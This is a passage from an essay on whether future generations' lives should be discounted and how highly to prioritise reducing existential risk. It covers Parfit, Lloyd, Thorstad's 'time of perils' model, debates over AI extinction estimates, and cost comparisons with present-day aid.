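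Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit argued in 1992 that the date of a harm matters no more in itself than its location. Parfit had earlier imagined someone leaving broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child 100 years later. The delay doesn't make the child's injury any less serious. Cowen and Parfit also thought that people should account for uncertainty and growing wealth directly, since neither has to increase at a fixed yearly rate. Leigh points out that a fixed discount rate of 5% a year would make Christopher Columbus count for more than all 8 billion people alive today.

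Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, defends the unpopular view that people have stronger duties to those who are closer in time. In his example, a woman trapped in a bunker can stop only one of two missiles. One would kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other would kill 6,000 in 70 years. Many people Lloyd has asked think she should save the 5,000. The 6,000 are no harder to picture, so he doubts that a weak imagination explains this reaction. He compares closeness in time to the ties that give people special duties to family and friends.

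Survey answers are less clear. In a 2003 study by Shane Frederick, 64% of respondents said that a death from pollution in 100 years was as bad as one next year. Yet the median respondent thought a programme would have to save 324 lives 100 years from now to be as good as one that saved 100 this year, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2% a year. Lloyd argues that the answers are compatible, because two deaths can be equally bad even if the duty to prevent the nearer one is stronger. But Frederick warned that asking for such a comparison may suggest that future lives should count for less, and that respondents may doubt a promise to save lives a century from now.

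In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen also defends discounting by arguing that people are permitted to favour generations closer to their own. Parfit had answered this kind of argument by saying that special ties don't justify discounting grave harms, and would support only a discount rate that declines over time. Mogensen finds neither reply convincing, but the first seems fairly strong, since a father may spend more on his own child's toys than on a stranger's but may not bury toxic waste where strangers' children will play.

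Even Lloyd's view would not make the distant future negligible, because he thinks discounting is plausible only if the weight of later harms levels off above zero. If that weight never fell below 10%, Bostrom's 10^16 lives would still count as at least 10^15, and saving one would cost at most $40 in the earlier calculation. Defeating the argument from future generations by discounting alone requires defending a rate that keeps reducing the weight of future lives indefinitely, which is much harder than defending some preference for people nearby.

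### What if the danger never ends?

The value of protecting Bostrom's billion years depends on how likely humanity is to survive them. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who think extinction is very likely this century have less reason to expect such a long future, so they should see less value in preventing extinction now.

His simplest model gives every century the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. Suppose a measure removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. It raises the chance of surviving the century by *f* × *r*. Survival is worth *v*/*r*, counting this century and the expected number of centuries after it. Multiplying the two gives

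*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

so the level of risk drops out. Halving a 20% risk is worth half a century of human life, and so is halving a 2% risk. A higher risk leaves more to remove, but it also makes the future that people would gain shorter.

Removing a hundredth of a 20% risk lowers the chance of extinction by 0.2 percentage points, which by Bostrom's count saves 20 trillion expected lives. In this model, the same reduction is worth a hundredth of a century, or one extra year for everyone alive. With 8 billion people, that equals 100 million lives of 80 years. If $400 billion bought such a reduction, each life would cost $4,000. Reducing existential risk would no longer outweigh everything else, but it could still compete with bednets on cost per life saved.

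The usual reply is that humanity is in a "time of perils" and the risk will fall sharply once people learn to control dangerous technologies. Thorstad calculates the value, on this view, of removing a tenth of this century's risk, assuming the risk stays at 20% a century until the perilous period ends.

| Length of the perilous period | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% a century | Later risk of 0.01% a century |
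|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 centuries | 16 centuries | 160 centuries |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 centuries | 2.8 centuries | 26.9 centuries |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 centuries | 0.1 centuries | 0.1 centuries |

The reply works only if the period of danger is short and the risk afterwards is tiny. Thorstad sees little reason to expect either, since future technologies will probably be more powerful than today's. International cooperation would help, but it would not change large countries' motives enough to produce such a large fall in risk. India and China each contain over 15% of the world's people, and the United States about 4%, so if these countries began to care about everyone, they would have at most about 25 times as many people to protect.

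Others think that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that new technology, rather than consumption, causes most of the risk, and that safety research can create new dangers. For example, a system that deflects asteroids could also steer one towards the Earth. More recent work by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, which Leigh cites, suggests that growth could either raise or lower the risk, depending on how it affects protection. Advanced AI might also end the dangerous period by helping to manage other risks, a possibility Thorstad leaves aside. The size of the long-term benefit is therefore very uncertain, but the objection doesn't affect the value of saving people alive now.

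In Growiec and Prettner's model, a family of constant size that cares about its descendants discounts the future at a rate equal to the yearly risk of extinction. If its members come to believe that this risk is 1%, they will give a benefit in 100 years only 37% of its full weight. Growiec and Prettner conclude that warnings about extinction can make people less willing to invest in preventing it. But a measure that permanently lowers the yearly risk also gives people more reason to care about the future, so warnings should discourage investment least for the most successful measures.

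### Can policy rest on such rough probabilities?

In 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Forecasters have no past extinctions to count and no accepted theory from which to calculate the risk, so their estimates are personal judgements expressed as numbers. A good record on ordinary questions doesn't help much, because it would rarely reveal that a forecaster always says 1% when the true chance is 0.01%.

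Bostrom replies that a risk can be hard to measure without being negligible. If you can't tell whether a cave contains a hungry lion, the cave is unsafe for you to enter. The comparison is only partly fair, because you give up almost nothing by staying out of a cave. Leigh adds that uncertainty is a reason for more caution when nobody would survive to learn from a mistake. But a government that accepts this still wouldn't know how much to give up for a small reduction in a risk it can't measure.

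Some measures can be justified without estimating the risk of extinction. Shulman and Thornley note that pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have happened about once a century, which suggests a yearly chance of 1%. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. They expect the pandemic measures they propose to lower it by at least that much and to cost less than $32 billion a year. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour policies that would do good even if the existential risk from AI were negligible.

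The dispute matters most for restrictions so harmful that only a high risk could justify them. Suppose a ban on some AI research would halve the risk of extinction from AI, but would harm society as much as a 1% chance of extinction. If the risk is 20%, as the Forecasting Research Institute's concerned group estimated, the ban would lower it by 10 percentage points and easily be justified. If the risk is 0.12%, as the sceptics estimated, the ban would lower it by only 0.06 points and do far more harm than good. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such estimates can't settle a decision like this, but rejecting the ban because the risk is small also relies on an estimate.

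### The claims of people who need help now

Some people think present, certain harms should take priority, because a child with malaria needs treatment today and a catastrophe may never come. Another reason is that a health programme may have a record of saving lives, while nobody can check whether a programme against extinction has worked. People may also have stronger duties to those who are already suffering, especially the poor, than to people who might be harmed later.

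The first reason justifies lowering a programme's expected benefit to allow for doubt about whether it will work, but lowering it again needs a further argument. The second reason doesn't always favour the smaller problem, because most victims of a catastrophe in the next decade would be people alive today. Using Ord's estimates, Shulman and Thornley put the average American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe at about 1% for the decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. If people have a claim to safer roads, they also have a claim to protection from a pandemic.

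A more serious objection is that we have duties to the badly off. A person might think it wrong to leave a sick child untreated even if spending the money on preventing a disaster would save slightly more lives on average. Cost–benefit analysis doesn't account for this view unless it gives extra weight to those in greatest need. But the money for reducing existential risk could come from much more expensive ways of saving lives, such as some transport and environmental regulation, rather than from treating children.

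Governments also have political reasons to focus on present harms. Leigh points out that future people can't vote, that every country would like others to pay for protection, and that a government gets little credit for a disaster that never happens. He wants governments to ask how a new technology affects the risk of extinction, as well as jobs and growth. This gives them a reason to look harder at prevention, though not to fund every proposed measure.

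### Would correcting people's errors change the ranking?

The psychological findings don't all support the same conclusion. The table shows how correcting each error would affect the priority of existential risk.

| Error | Effect of correcting it |
|---|---|
| Treating a small probability as zero | Raises the priority of risks people had dismissed |
| Giving a stated small probability too much weight | Lowers it |
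| Taking a history without catastrophe as proof of safety | Raises it, mainly for human-made risks |
| Reacting to a dreadful outcome whatever its odds | Lowers it for frightening but very improbable risks |
| Caring little more as the number of victims grows | Raises it |
| Overlooking the future that extinction would prevent | Raises it, if future people count |
| Judging risks by the examples that come to mind | Raises it for unfamiliar risks and lowers it for those in the news |
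| Responding too little to differences between risks | Moves money towards the measures that reduce risk most |

The table omits delay because most of the experiments involved prizes a few months away, so its effect on concern about distant disasters is unclear.

The sizes of the errors matter more than how many there are in each direction. Under the 1992 version of prospect theory, people give a 1 in 1,000 chance about eight times the weight they should, so correcting that error would divide their concern by eight. But someone equally troubled by extinction and by the destruction of a city of one million would have to multiply their concern about extinction by 8,000 to make it proportionate to the number of deaths. Correcting both errors would raise the priority of a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction about a thousandfold, without counting future generations. Few people are completely insensitive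 to numbers, so the real change would be smaller, but probably still an increase.

Better reasoning can also lower the estimated probability, as Coleman and colleagues' short course seems to have done. Its participants' lower estimate of 5% cuts the expected loss by more than half, but still implies 400 million expected deaths.
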